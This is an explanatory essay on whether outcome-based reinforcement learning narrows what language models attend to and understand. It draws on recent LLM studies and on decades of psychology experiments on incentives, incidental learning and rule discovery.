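# Does Outcome-Based Reward Narrow What a Trained Model Attends to and Understands?

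## What is being asked, and why suspect that reward narrows a model?

In outcome-based reward training, a language model writes an answer, a program checks the final result, and training makes answers that pass more likely. The intermediate steps are not rewarded separately. Developers use the method mainly for mathematics and programming, where a program can do the checking, and it has made models much better at both. Its other effects are less clear. The training might make a model attend to less of its input, or understand less, than it otherwise would.

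In the November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel that reinforcement learning (RL) might make models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused", though he added that it also makes them more aware in some ways. He was puzzled that models score well on hard tests yet blunder in ordinary use. In his example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second bug while fixing it. When the programmer points out the second bug, the model apologises and brings back the first.

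Language models do sometimes break one thing while fixing another. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) followed models as they repeatedly repaired the files that configure cloud servers. It counted 2,639 cases in which a repair broke a check that had been passing, and in 36.6% of them a later repair fixed the check. The checks that switched most often between passing and failing all concerned access permissions. In *ChainSWE* (2026), a test in which a model fixes several bugs in the same software one after another, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at one point repaired the current bug but broke something that had worked before. These papers observed finished models and didn't compare the same model before and after RL, so they provide no evidence about the cause. It also isn't obvious that models break things because they are unaware of them. For *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*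 (2026), annotators labelled 384 failures by hand. The model had forgotten or overwritten an earlier constraint in 16.4% of them, but the main source of the breakages was conflict between new and old requirements.

Sutskever called the single-mindedness idea the "more whimsical" of two explanations and offered no experiment to support it. In his other explanation, the narrowness comes from how developers choose training tasks, not from reward itself. In the earlier stage of training, developers did not have to choose, because they used all the text they could get. For RL, they must decide which tasks to build, and because they want good test scores on release day, they take inspiration from the tests, perhaps without meaning to. If models generalise poorly beyond what they have practised, they will then do very well on tests and badly elsewhere.

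He then compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever thought today's models resemble the first, only more so. The comparison gives little support to the single-mindedness conjecture, because both students worked at the same kind of problem for the same kind of success, so the reward does not differ between them. The story also does not show that practice did any harm. When Patel asked what the student with 100 hours had going for them beforehand, Sutskever's answer was the "it" factor, meaning talent. Testing whether practice narrows a person or a model would require a comparison with the same person or model before the practice, or after the same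 amount of practice at something else.

### One problem through three kinds of training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, uses a small problem that is easy to follow through each stage: what is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20? The eight primes below 20 add up to 77.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's illustration, a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with more quiz questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Given the primes problem, it might well produce the next exercise on the worksheet, even if it could do the sum.

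In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce a worked answer to the question, written by a person or another model. The objective is still next-token prediction, but it now applies only to the answer. Every token of the answer is a target, including the list of primes, the running totals, the wording and the 77.

In RL, the model writes several answers of its own instead of seeing a worked one, and each answer gets a score. Training on the model's own answers is called on-policy. For the primes problem, a program extracts the final number and gives a score of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. An answer that counts 1 as a prime reaches 78 and scores 0. An answer that leaves out 2 and 13 but counts 15 as a prime reaches 77 by luck and scores 1, the same as a flawless answer. When a program does the checking, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable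 rewards (RLVR).

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, define the quantity that training tries to maximise, which in simpler notation is

$$\frac{\text{average of } r(x,y)}{c} \;-\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here x is a problem from the training set, y is an answer from the current model π<sub>θ</sub>, r is the reward, averaged over many problems and answers, and c is a constant that sets how much the reward counts. The last term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of a reference model, typically the model at the start of RL. Only r measures performance on the task. The KL term keeps the model near its starting point, and Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models have dropped it.

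Two features of this set-up make the suspicion reasonable. First, r is a single number for a whole answer, so a model gets no extra reward for noticing something that doesn't change the final result. Second, SFT usually goes through its examples once or twice, whereas RLVR, by Lambert's account, may go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. That sounds much like the student with 10,000 hours. But the set-up alone doesn't settle the matter, because Lambert also points to Tülu 3, an openly documented model that kept its abilities across a broad set of other tasks after RL on mathematics problems alone.

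### Four things "narrower" could mean

People who say that RL narrows a model may have any of four claims in mind, and each has its own test.

- The model loses abilities it had. Test: give it tasks from outside the training target before and after RL, and compare the scores.
- The model ignores relevant information in front of it. Test: change a detail that ought to change the answer, and see whether it does. With 24 in place of 20, the prime 23 joins the list and the sum is 100, so a model that still answers 77 has not used the detail.
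- The model relies on shortcut cues, features that go along with the rewarded answer in training without making it right. Test: break the link between the cue and the right answer, and see whether accuracy falls. If the longest option was always correct in training, make it wrong.
- The model finds fewer kinds of solution. Test: draw many answers to each problem and count the problems with at least one correct answer among k tries (pass@k), or count the different methods among the correct answers.

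Ignoring information and relying on shortcut cues often go together, because a model that relies on a cue has less need of the real evidence. They are still separate faults, since a model can overlook a missing premise even when no cue is available.

In practice, one claim about narrowing can also hold for a model while another fails. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model and then trained saved copies of it on mathematics problems by different methods. After SFT, the model could solve many more grade-school mathematics problems within 32 tries (pass@32). The same kind of training lowered its scores on six tests unrelated to mathematics by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points. The model had become narrower by the test for lost abilities but broader by the test for range of solutions, so a single verdict on "narrowing"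 would leave out one of the results.

### What "attends to" and "understands" mean

Here, a model attends to a piece of information if the information changes its output or if the model learns it in training. We can test whether information affects a particular answer by removing or altering it and seeing whether the answer changes. What the model learns in training includes incidental learning, which is learning things that the task didn't require or reward.

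"Attention" is also the name of a calculation inside the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. For each token, each of many attention heads assigns weights to that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to one, and the head uses them to average the information those tokens carry. The weights are a poor map of what the model is looking at, because a head can give a large weight to a token that contributes almost nothing. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that in a typical prompt to Meta's Llama 405B, almost 80% of the attention falls on the first token, a marker that only opens the text. The paper attributes this to heads that put most of their weight there when they have nothing to contribute. In one head it examined in a smaller model, the marker carried very little information, so the average was close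 to zero and the head barely changed the other tokens.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, showed that very different attention weights could yield the same prediction in earlier language networks. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review later work, including experiments in which removing heavily weighted tokens often made little difference while removing lightly weighted ones sometimes ruined the result. They conclude that intervention, such as switching off part of the network and observing the effect, provides stronger evidence than looking at the weights. If a model's answers no longer responded to changes in the prompt after RL, that would therefore show that it used less of the prompt, whereas more concentrated attention weights alone would not.

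"Understands" also needs a careful definition, and it is easiest to define by tests. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from human understanding, which involves bodily and conscious experience. This section concerns only functional understanding, which can be tested in at least three ways.

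The most familiar test is transfer, in which the model applies what it learned in one setting to another that calls for the same principle. *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025) treats transfer as a defining mark of understanding, and adds that the model's decisions should rest on the right factors. Another test is whether the model notices when a premise has changed or is missing. If someone asks for the sum of all primes less than a number but forgets to give the number, the model should abstain, which here means saying what is missing. The remaining test is whether the model can answer new questions about the same material. A model that has worked out the sum of the primes below 20 should be able to say how many there are and which pairs differ by two.

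Scores on standard exams are not enough to show what a model understands. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams written for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do. An exam can be short because its questions catch the usual human mistakes. A model might answer them all correctly and still hold a version of the concept that no person would arrive at, and the researchers found this to be common in the models they tested. The problem is worse after training on an outcome reward, because the exam questions are then often the same kind that the model was rewarded for answering correctly.

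### Narrower than what?

Published results on RL disagree partly because they compare the trained model with different things.

Researchers can check whether RL took something away by comparing the trained model with the base model, or with whatever model the RL run began from, provided they measure the starting model fairly. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when it was given 64 attempts at each. Much of what a short RL run had added was formatting, although a much longer run did modestly improve reasoning itself. Disturbed formatting could presumably be mistaken for a lost ability, just as better formatting can be mistaken for a new one. The effect of RL also depends on what pretraining covered. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in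 *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found that RL raised pass@128 only on tasks that pretraining had covered thinly, and only with training problems at the edge of what the model could do. Researchers who start from differently prepared models can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either having made a mistake.

Comparing RL with SFT on the same problems isolates the effect of the training method, which helps test Sutskever's two explanations. If developers' choice of tasks causes the narrowness, a model that imitates solutions to those tasks should end up about as narrow as one that earns rewards on them. If the reward causes it, the rewarded model should be narrower. Bansal and colleagues found the reverse. RL applied directly to the pretrained models left scores on the six general tests essentially unchanged and raised pass@32,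 while SFT on the same problems lowered the test scores by 4 to 8 points. When RL came after SFT, however, pass@32 fell slightly from the level SFT had reached, leaving the model narrower than the SFT model it started from but still broader than the original. These were small models with an unusually large share of mathematics in their pretraining, and the researchers leave open whether the pattern holds at the scale of leading models.

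A comparison with SFT can also mislead if one of the methods has barely worked. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built tasks on diagnosing failed training runs. In their pilot, SFT on 1,200 demonstrations brought the score on the harder tasks to 0.785, while 15 steps of RL moved it only from 0.311 to 0.314. A model that has changed so little will have forgotten little, so its retention shouldn't be credited to the reward. Bansal and colleagues avoid this problem because they ran both methods until progress stopped. On all but the earliest copies, RL got more grade-school problems right on the first try than SFT with one worked solution per problem.

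Finally, one can compare a narrow reward with a broader one. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) held the training algorithm and the number of prompts fixed and varied the kind of prompt and the kind of reward. One reward was a program's check of the answer. The other was a score from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. Training with the reward model on open-ended prompts improved conversation a great deal, and it also improved reasoning and programming. RLVR improved reasoning, but its gains in conversation levelled off far lower. The RLVR model was better at conversation than it had been before training but worse than the model trained with the reward model, so whether it counts as narrow depends on which of those two it is compared with.

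## Do incentives narrow what people notice and remember?

In the 1950s, psychologists began testing whether incentives narrow what people notice and remember. These experiments usually offer people money for learning one thing, then give them a surprise test on something else that was in plain view. If money narrows attention, people offered a bonus should learn more of what it rewards and less of everything around it. Some experiments have found this, but many haven't. The clearest evidence of narrowing came from experiments that rewarded speed.

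### Easterbrook's hypothesis

Easterbrook (1959), in *The effect of emotion on cue utilization and the organization of behavior*, proposed that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues that a person or animal uses. A cue is any piece of information in the situation, and arousal can come from hunger, anxiety or the prospect of a bonus. Tolman had already suggested, based on work with rats, that very strong motivation produces narrow mental maps. Easterbrook generalized the idea and used it to explain why arousal can either improve or ruin performance.

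*Selective Attention and Incidental Learning* (Fennell, 1970) sets out the argument that a relaxed person uses both relevant and irrelevant cues, and that the irrelevant ones interfere with the task. As arousal rises, the irrelevant cues drop out first, so performance improves. After that, more arousal can only remove cues that the task needs, and performance falls. Performance therefore starts to fall at lower arousal on tasks that need many cues than on tasks that need few. Someone may thread a needle well under pressure that would make them miss a cyclist at a busy junction. *The effects of two kinds of drive on intentional and incidental learning* (Keenan, 1962) states the hypothesis that arousal may help or hurt the learning of relevant cues but always impairs incidental learning, which is the learning of irrelevant ones.

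Fennell pointed out that this argument doesn't explain how arousal could affect relevant and irrelevant cues differently. If arousal simply narrows attention, it helps only when the relevant cue happens to fall within the narrower focus. If people really do lose the irrelevant cues first, something other than arousal must determine which cues are irrelevant, presumably the person's own idea of what the task requires.

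There are two explanations of why an incentive might narrow learning. The arousal explanation is that excitement itself narrows learning. If so, anxiety or the threat of an electric shock should narrow learning as much as money does, and it shouldn't matter much what the money is for. The limited-capacity explanation is that people can take in only so much at a time, and an incentive changes what they use that capacity for. Bruner, Matter and Papanek suggested something close to this in 1955. Being ready for many different cues makes it harder to recognise any one of them, so a learner in a hurry gives up breadth for speed. On this explanation, narrowing should depend on how scarce attention is and whether the extra material helps to earn the reward.

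### Bahrick's coloured shapes

Easterbrook drew partly on Harry Bahrick's experiments. In a thesis on incidental learning, Laver (1962) describes one that Bahrick ran with Fitts and Rankin in 1952. People earned a bonus for following a moving target while also handling three occasional side tasks. Higher pay improved their tracking but worsened their performance on the side tasks.

In Bahrick's 1954 memory experiment, college students learned a sequence of 14 shapes, made up of seven shapes that each appeared twice. The shapes came up one at a time, three seconds apart, and the students had to name each one before it appeared. Each shape had a coloured filling, which nobody had asked the students to learn. One group could earn between 10 cents and $1.50, depending on how many run-throughs they needed to get the whole sequence right. The experimenter told the other group that he wanted to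 know whether people could learn the sequence without trying very hard.

The students with the bonus learned the shapes faster, but they recognised fewer of the accompanying colours on the surprise test. This could be because faster learners had seen the colours fewer times, but according to Laver, the difference remained when Bahrick controlled for the rate of learning. The comparison group is a more serious weakness. Laver says Bahrick told these students to treat the task like an uninteresting lecture, so some of the difference may have arisen because they were bored and looked at the colours more.

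Kausler, Trapp and Brewer repeated the experiment in 1959 with anxiety in place of money. In one version they compared students with very high and very low scores on an anxiety questionnaire, and in another they gave some students instructions that put their pride at stake. The anxious and the pressured students learned the shapes better, as Bahrick's bonus group had, but remembered the colours no worse than the others. Keenan also found no effect on memory for colours, after making some students fail a rigged perception test, keeping some smokers off cigarettes for two hours, and doing both to a third group. That result is weak evidence, because each group had only ten students and the treatments did not affect how well they learned the shapes either.

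Kausler and Trapp argued that anxiety energises every response, relevant or not, whereas a money reward directs effort towards the response that earns it. This would preserve Bahrick's result but not Easterbrook's general claim. But even with money, Bahrick's result did not hold up well. Fennell collected ten comparisons in which people learned shapes or nonsense syllables under a stronger or weaker incentive, with colours or two-digit numbers as the incidental material.

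| Experiment | Pace | Incidental material | Effect of the stronger incentive on incidental learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrick, 1954 | 3 seconds | Colour inside the shape | Lower |
| Kausler and Trapp, 1962 | 4 seconds | Number beside the syllable | Lower |
| Kausler and Trapp, 1962 | 4 seconds | Number 6 cm away | Higher |
| Kausler and Trapp, 1962 (two comparisons) | 2 seconds | Number beside the syllable or 6 cm away | No difference |
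| Dornbush, 1965 (four comparisons) | 2 seconds | Colour inside, beside or an inch from the shape | No difference |
| Kausler, Laughlin and Trapp, 1963 (children) | 2 seconds | Colour inside the shape | Higher |

The stronger incentive lowered incidental learning in two comparisons, raised it in two and made no difference in six. All six null results came at the two-second pace. Fennell notes that people tend to pick up less incidental material at a fast pace, so there may have been little incidental learning for an incentive to reduce. The slower experiments are more informative, and in them attention seems to have moved rather than narrowed. In Kausler and Trapp's experiment, the stronger incentive reduced memory for numbers right beside the syllables. It improved memory for numbers six centimetres away, but people with the stronger incentive also learned the syllables less well in that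 condition.

### Is it arousal or the allocation of attention?

Fennell's wider count is evidence against the arousal explanation. She found 52 comparisons between more and less aroused people, on many kinds of task. Cue use shrank as Easterbrook's hypothesis predicts in 19 of them but not in 30, and she could not classify the other three. Two experiments tested the idea literally by measuring how far to the side people could see, and found that aroused people had wider visual fields.

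Wachtel's 1968 experiment comes closest to separating the effect of arousal from the effect of what good performance is worth. People tracked a target and also responded to occasional lights off to the side. Some could avoid an electric shock by performing well, while others were threatened with a shock they could not avoid. Those who could not avoid the shock reacted to the side lights more slowly than people under no threat, but those who could avoid it did not slow down. Both groups had reason to be nervous, so nervousness alone doesn't explain the difference. Fennell suggests that the side lights counted towards the score that kept the shock away, which gave people a reason to keep watching them.

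Arousal may still have its own effect, at least under threat. McNamara and Fisch (1964) had people learn six words in large capitals, each with four small three-letter words scattered around it. People who could earn a bonus for speed and accuracy remembered fewer of the small words than people in a relaxed group, and people who faced an unavoidable shock remembered the fewest. The few small words that the threatened people remembered had been close to the large word, while those that the bonus group remembered had been spread evenly over the card, as in the relaxed group. The threat seems to have shrunk the area people attended to, whereas the bonus left that area unchanged but made people take in less of what was irrelevant to earning it. The bonus result therefore fits the limited-capacity explanation better.

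### A speed goal in visual search

In *Goal orientation shifts attentional focus and impairs reward-motivated memory*, Skalaban, Neeson and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to how people ordinarily look at things. Sixty adults searched 30 black-and-white scenes, each with a hidden object that didn't belong, such as a piece of fruit in the New York skyline. They had 30 seconds to find and click on each object, and did not know beforehand what it would be.

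Half of them, the feedback group, were told that they were practising for a later round in which they would earn money for finding objects quickly and accurately. After each scene they saw how long they had taken and how much they would have earned if the round had counted. The control group knew nothing about the paid round and saw only whether they had found the object. Nobody earned money for the 30 practice scenes. Both groups then did the same three very easy paid searches, so that any effect of receiving money would be equal. Finally, both groups took surprise memory tests on the practice scenes, covering only objects that the person had found.

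| Study 1 | Feedback group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found | 85% | 90% |
| Average search time | 5.88 seconds | 7.13 seconds |
| Memory for objects (d′) | 1.87 | 2.35 |
| Correct scene chosen for a remembered object | 65% | 73% |

The measure d′ compares how often people correctly recognise an old object with how often they mistake a new one for an old one. Zero means they cannot tell old from new, and higher is better. In the scene test, people chose between two scenes they had searched, so guessing would give 50%. The differences in search time, object recognition and scene memory were statistically significant, but the differences in objects found and in memory for where the object had been in the scene were not.

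The feedback group had worse memory even for the object they had searched for and clicked on, so inattention to the edges of the picture doesn't explain the result. A person can do well at the search by noticing that something doesn't belong and clicking on it, without thinking about what it is. The feedback group also looked at each scene for about a second less, which could have weakened their memory, but the differences remained when the researchers controlled for search time.

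In Study 2, all 64 students had to name each object after finding it. The feedback group was again faster (7.54 seconds against 9.07) and found about as many objects as the other group. This time the two groups did not differ significantly in memory for objects (2.93 against 3.16) or for scenes (72% against 77%). The speed goal remained, but naming the objects also required students to think about what they had found.

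This fits the idea that the speed goal had reduced how much people thought about the objects, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Scores for object memory were close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference to show, although the researchers tried analyses meant to allow for that. The feedback group still scored slightly lower on both measures, and for scenes the gap had only shrunk from eight percentage points to five. With groups of this size, a real difference could easily exist in both studies but reach statistical significance in only one.

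Study 3 made thinking about the object part of the timed task. Seventy-six people each did one block of searches online with feedback and one without. After clicking on an object, they had to say where it would most likely belong, such as a kitchen or a toolshed, and the feedback showed how quickly they had done this accurately. People were not faster with the incentive, averaging 11.14 seconds with feedback and 11.31 without. Memory didn't differ either, at 0.91 against 0.95 for objects, with no significant difference for scenes.

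Skalaban and colleagues also found that people who sped up more under feedback tended to remember objects better under feedback. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.27, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation between people, and there was no correlation for scenes. They interpret this as a sign that an incentive improves memory when thinking about the object is part of the goal. It could equally mean that some people were more alert during one block than the other, which would make them both faster and better at remembering. The researchers did not preregister any of the three studies, and they ran this analysis after the group comparison found no effect.

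Even Study 1 provides little evidence about money, because the feedback group differed from the control group in having a speed goal, a running report of their times and the promise of pay. Any of these could have harmed memory. Time pressure alone may not be enough. Skalaban and colleagues cite a similar search experiment by Nachtnebel and colleagues (2023), in which cutting some trials short did not harm later memory, although counting backwards during the search did. No one measured attention or arousal, for instance by tracking eye movements or heart rate, so narrowed attention remains an inference from the memory scores.

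### When reward improves memory

Most research on reward and memory finds that reward helps people remember. *Memory and Reward-Based Learning* (Knowlton and Castel, 2021) reviews experiments on value-directed remembering, the tendency to remember what is worth most. In the standard task, people see 12 words, each worth a different number of points from 1 to 12, and earn the points for every word they recall. Over several lists, they learn that they can't remember everything, and they put their effort into the valuable words.

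A simple index separates how much people remember from how selective they are:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{points earned} - \text{points expected by chance}}{\text{best possible points} - \text{points expected by chance}}$$

All three quantities are calculated for the number of words the person recalled. Someone who recalls the words worth 12, 10, 9 and 8 earns 39 points. Four words picked without regard to value would earn 26 points on average, and the best four would earn 42, so the selectivity is (39 − 26)/(42 − 26), or about 0.81. A person with no preference for valuable words scores around zero. Healthy people in their seventies recall far fewer words than young adults but are about as selective. Here narrowing is a sensible use of limited memory, because each low-value word learned may take the place of a high-value one.

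Some of the benefit arises without deliberate effort. In one experiment that Knowlton and Castel describe, the researchers told people to forget certain words straight after showing them, so people had no reason to try to learn them. They still recognised the high-value words better than the low-value ones. In another experiment, people collected rewards while moving through a maze on a screen, and a day later they better remembered unrelated objects that had appeared close to a reward. The likely mechanism is dopamine, a chemical messenger that the brain releases when a reward is better than expected and that seems to help recent memories last. This effect runs against narrowing, because it strengthens memory for things that played no part in earning the reward. It sometimes appears only after a day's delay, so experiments that test memory within minutes, as Bahrick's did, could miss it.

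Incentives may also make people remember some details less well. When people study words of different value, they remember the meaning of the valuable words better but the colour those words appeared in less well. This resembles Bahrick's result with coloured shapes, and it occurred without threat or much time pressure. Knowlton and Castel interpret this to mean that people concentrate on a valuable word's meaning and neglect how it looks.

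### What the incentive has to be tied to

The limited-capacity explanation accounts for more of these results than arousal does. It also predicts that an incentive should stop helping when people have no attention to spare, and Wieth (2005) found this in *The Influence of Motivation on Cognitive Mechanisms Involved in Problem Solving*. People with an incentive solved more problems and later remembered more of them, though they had spent no longer on each. When they also had to monitor a series of tones, the incentive no longer improved their solving, and they processed the problems more superficially than people without an incentive. The first result is evidence against the view that rewards simply make people process material superficially. Solving a problem requires thinking about its contents, so the incentive encouraged the same kind of thinking that helped on the memory test.

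Incentives seem to narrow attention when people can earn the reward without taking in everything in front of them, and when attention is scarce enough that taking in the rest would leave less for the rewarded task. Rewarding speed creates both conditions. Bahrick's students earned more if they needed fewer run-throughs, McNamara and Fisch offered bonuses for fast and accurate work, and the feedback group in Study 1 was watching a clock. In Wachtel's experiment, by contrast, attending to the side lights helped people avoid the shock, and they continued to notice the lights.

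An incentive for speed doesn't guarantee narrowing, since Dornbush offered much the same bonus as Bahrick and found no such effect, and the schoolchildren learned more of the colours when they had something to gain. Kausler and his colleagues guessed that the children had tried to learn everything in front of them, whether or not it counted. If so, what people believe the reward is for matters as well as what it is actually for. A natural next experiment would offer everyone the same money and vary only what earns it, paying one group for finding the object quickly and another for knowing what it was. Skalaban and colleagues call for a related experiment that would separate the speed goal from the feedback. Until someone runs such experiments, there is better reason to attribute narrowing to the pressure to be fast than to the money.

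## Do incentives make people worse at understanding and finding rules?

A person can earn a reward without knowing why what they did worked. If the reward encourages them to repeat it, they may never find out. Barry Schwartz, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, tested this idea in the 1980s and concluded that rewarding people for success is a bad way to teach them to discover rules. Later experiments give his conclusion mixed support. Much seems to depend on whether people can earn the reward without finding the rule.

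### Two keys and 70 ways to succeed

Schwartz (1982), in *Reinforcement-Induced Behavioral Stereotypy*, reported seven experiments with 115 undergraduates. To earn a reward, a student had to press each of two keys four times, in any order. Writing L for left and R for right, LLLLRRRR succeeded and so did LRLRLRLR. The number of successful sequences is

$$\binom{8}{4} = \frac{8!}{4!\,4!} = 70$$

In the first experiment, all 70 sequences earned the reward, but students still settled into fixed ones. When Schwartz stopped the rewards in the second experiment, the sequences became more varied. In the third, only some of the 70 sequences earned the reward, and students settled into those.

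So far, nothing suggests a failure of understanding. Someone who has found a sequence that works has no reason to try the other 69. The fourth experiment supports this reading. Schwartz still gave rewards, but told students to find the rule that determined which sequences earned them. This gave the students a reason to explore, and they did not fall into a fixed pattern.

In the fifth experiment, students who had first practised earning rewards for successful sequences were worse at discovering rules afterwards. A habit of repeating what works could explain this. Suppose the rule is that a sequence must begin with the left key. LLLLRRRR earns the reward every time, but it would also do so if the rule were "end with the right key" or "finish with one key before starting on the other", so repeating it provides no new information. A student can separate these rules only by trying a sequence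 that might fail, such as LRRRRLLL. If that sequence also earns the reward, the two alternative rules are wrong.

In the seventh experiment, the earlier practice interfered with rule discovery whether or not the rewards continued during the search. This makes it less likely that the students were just unwilling to risk their earnings. They seem to have carried over a habit from the practice. Schwartz proposed that reward encourages people to repeat what has worked, until separate actions become a single unit of behaviour.

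### Was the reward to blame?

In the practice sessions, students both received rewards and got into the habit of repeating themselves. Schwartz (1988) acknowledged in a later chapter, *The Experimental Synthesis Of Behavior*, that either could matter. He also described four further experiments in which rewarded practice on particular successful patterns hurt performance on later tasks, even when those tasks differed substantially from the practice.

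*Reinforcement, stereotypy, and rule discovery* (Steele, Hayes and Brownstein, 1990) added a comparison that helps to separate the two. One group of college students practised with rewards that depended on pressing the keys in a particular sequence. Another practised with rewards that did not depend on what they pressed, and a third had no practice. All three groups then tried to discover rules. Each problem required four presses on each key, as in Schwartz's task, plus a further condition that the students had to work out.

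The two groups that practised were equally repetitive while doing so, even though only one had to press a particular sequence to earn a reward. Steele and colleagues suggest that the repetition may come from doing the same task over and over. Their comparison doesn't fully rule out the reward as a cause, because a reward given regardless of what a student presses still follows some sequence, and the student may repeat that sequence in the belief that it worked.

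Their result on rule discovery is harder for Schwartz to explain. All three groups solved the same number of problems in the same number of trials. If a repetitive habit, whatever its cause, were enough to interfere with finding rules, both practised groups should have done worse than the newcomers.

The results may differ because Schwartz's students could choose any of 70 sequences, whereas Steele's contingent group had to produce a particular one. People might drop a sequence more easily when the task changes if the task had required it than if they had settled into it by themselves. Nobody has shown that this explains the disagreement, though, and for now the evidence that rewarded practice does harm comes mainly from Schwartz's own experiments.

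### Rewarding variety

When Schwartz rewarded students for varying their sequences in his sixth experiment, they did vary them, as we would expect if reward produces repetition because repetition earns the reward. But they used routines that met the requirement with as little variation as possible. For example, if each sequence only has to differ from the one before, a person can keep alternating between two sequences.

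Pigeons did even worse in Schwartz (1982), *Failure To Produce Response Variability With Reinforcement*, where a bird received food only if it pecked each of two keys four times in a different order from its previous sequence. No pigeon produced more than a few different sequences or obtained more than half of the available food. Schwartz took this as evidence that reward leads to repetition even when repetition reduces the rewards the animal gets.

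Page and Neuringer showed in 1985 that the rules of the task caused the problem. A fifth peck on either key ended the trial without food, so a bird that varied its pecks freely would usually fail. A simulated bird pecking at random under these rules earned food on only 29% of trials. When Page and Neuringer dropped the requirement of four pecks on each key and required only that each sequence of eight pecks differ from the previous one, real pigeons earned food on more than 90% of trials.

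The birds might still have varied their pecks only because they sometimes went without food, which is known to make behaviour more variable. To check, Page and Neuringer gave each bird food in the same pattern it had received before, but regardless of what it pecked. The sequences became less varied, so the birds had been varying them at least partly because variety was rewarded. Schwartz accepted in 1988 that reward could make pigeons behave almost randomly.

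*Detrimental Effects of Reward* (Eisenberger and Cameron, 1996) describes similar evidence in people. In one experiment, adults praised preschool children for each new pattern they made with building blocks, and the patterns became more novel. But the praise also showed the children what the adults wanted, so it may have worked as an instruction as much as a reward.

These results fit Schwartz's sixth experiment better than they may seem to. Reward can increase variety, but learners tend to vary their behavior only about as much as the reward demands, and his students needed very little variety to earn it. Variety also doesn't necessarily show understanding. A pigeon that pecks at random has learned to avoid repeating itself, but to find a rule, a learner has to choose variations that test an idea. The same caution applies to the range of solutions a rewarded language model produces.

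### Paying people to find a rule

Schwartz's students could earn rewards without knowing the rule. Osborn Popp, Newell and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when payment depends on learning the rule, in *Can Cognitive Discovery Be Incentivized With Money?* They used a classic task with eight cards, each showing a square or a triangle, large or small, black or white. Four cards belong to group A and four to group B. People guess the group of one card at a time, learn whether they were right, and then take a test on all eight.

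The rule may be as simple as "large shapes are in group A". A harder rule puts black triangles and white squares in group A, so knowing only a card's colour or only its shape doesn't help. Other rules have an exception, and the hardest groupings have no simple rule, so people have to memorise the cards.

In five experiments, people had to learn the grouping rule. In the sixth, the rule stayed on the screen, and people only had to say whether a display of 24 cards had more from group A or group B.

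| Experiment | People | Bonus on offer | Effect of a larger bonus on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: learn the grouping | 418 | 6.25%, 50% or 100% chance of $10 for a perfect test | No clear effect |
| 2: same, with twice the practice | 97 | 6.25% or 100% chance of $10 | No clear effect |
| 3: same, with certain payment | 93 | Up to $0.64 or up to $10 | No clear effect |
| 4: each person plays for both amounts | 31 | Up to $0.08 or up to $4.92 per game | No clear effect |
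| 5: larger, preregistered version of 4 | 318 | Up to $0.08 or up to $4.92 per game | No clear effect |
| 6: apply a rule that is given | 200 | 0 to 32 points per question, towards a chance of $10 | Small improvement |

In the sixth experiment, people took much longer over the questions that were worth more and were slightly more accurate on them, so they evidently cared about the money. In the first five, a larger bonus had no clear effect on how long people took over the test either. Osborn Popp and colleagues suggest that discovering a rule depends on things that effort can't easily increase, such as working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. But since people didn't clearly take longer for a larger bonus, they may not have tried any harder. The researchers acknowledge that much larger sums might have made a difference.

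Pay brought no benefit, but the experiments together give little reason to think it did harm. In the second experiment, people with the larger bonus did slightly worse on one kind of rule. The paper treats this as inconclusive, although its reported interval for the estimate, from −0.04 to −0.005, excludes zero. In the fifth experiment, which had far more people, the results for the same kind of rule leaned slightly the other way.

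The results don't firmly rule out a small benefit either. For the three kinds of rule in the fifth experiment, the data were between 1.6 and 5 times as likely if the bonus made no difference as if it helped, which is modest evidence against a benefit. And because everyone in the learning experiments could earn something, the experiments compare small rewards with large ones and don't test whether people would have learned better with no reward.

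The results are also compatible with Schwartz's. Everyone in the first five experiments knew there was a grouping to learn, and repeating one answer would not have earned the bonus. Participants were in much the same position as the students in Schwartz's fourth experiment, who had been told to look for a rule and did not become repetitive.

### When there is no known procedure

In *The Detrimental Effects of Reward on Performance*, McGraw (1978) drew a distinction similar to the one between applying a rule and discovering one. When people already know the procedure for a task, such as adding up a column of figures, a reward should help because more effort produces more correct sums. But he argued that a reward can make performance worse when people must first work out how to do the task.

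In Sam Glucksberg's 1962 experiment, people had to fix a candle to a wall using a box of tacks. The solution was to empty the box and use it as a shelf. An incentive slowed people down when the tacks were in the box, but sped them up when the box was already empty and its use as a shelf was easier to see.

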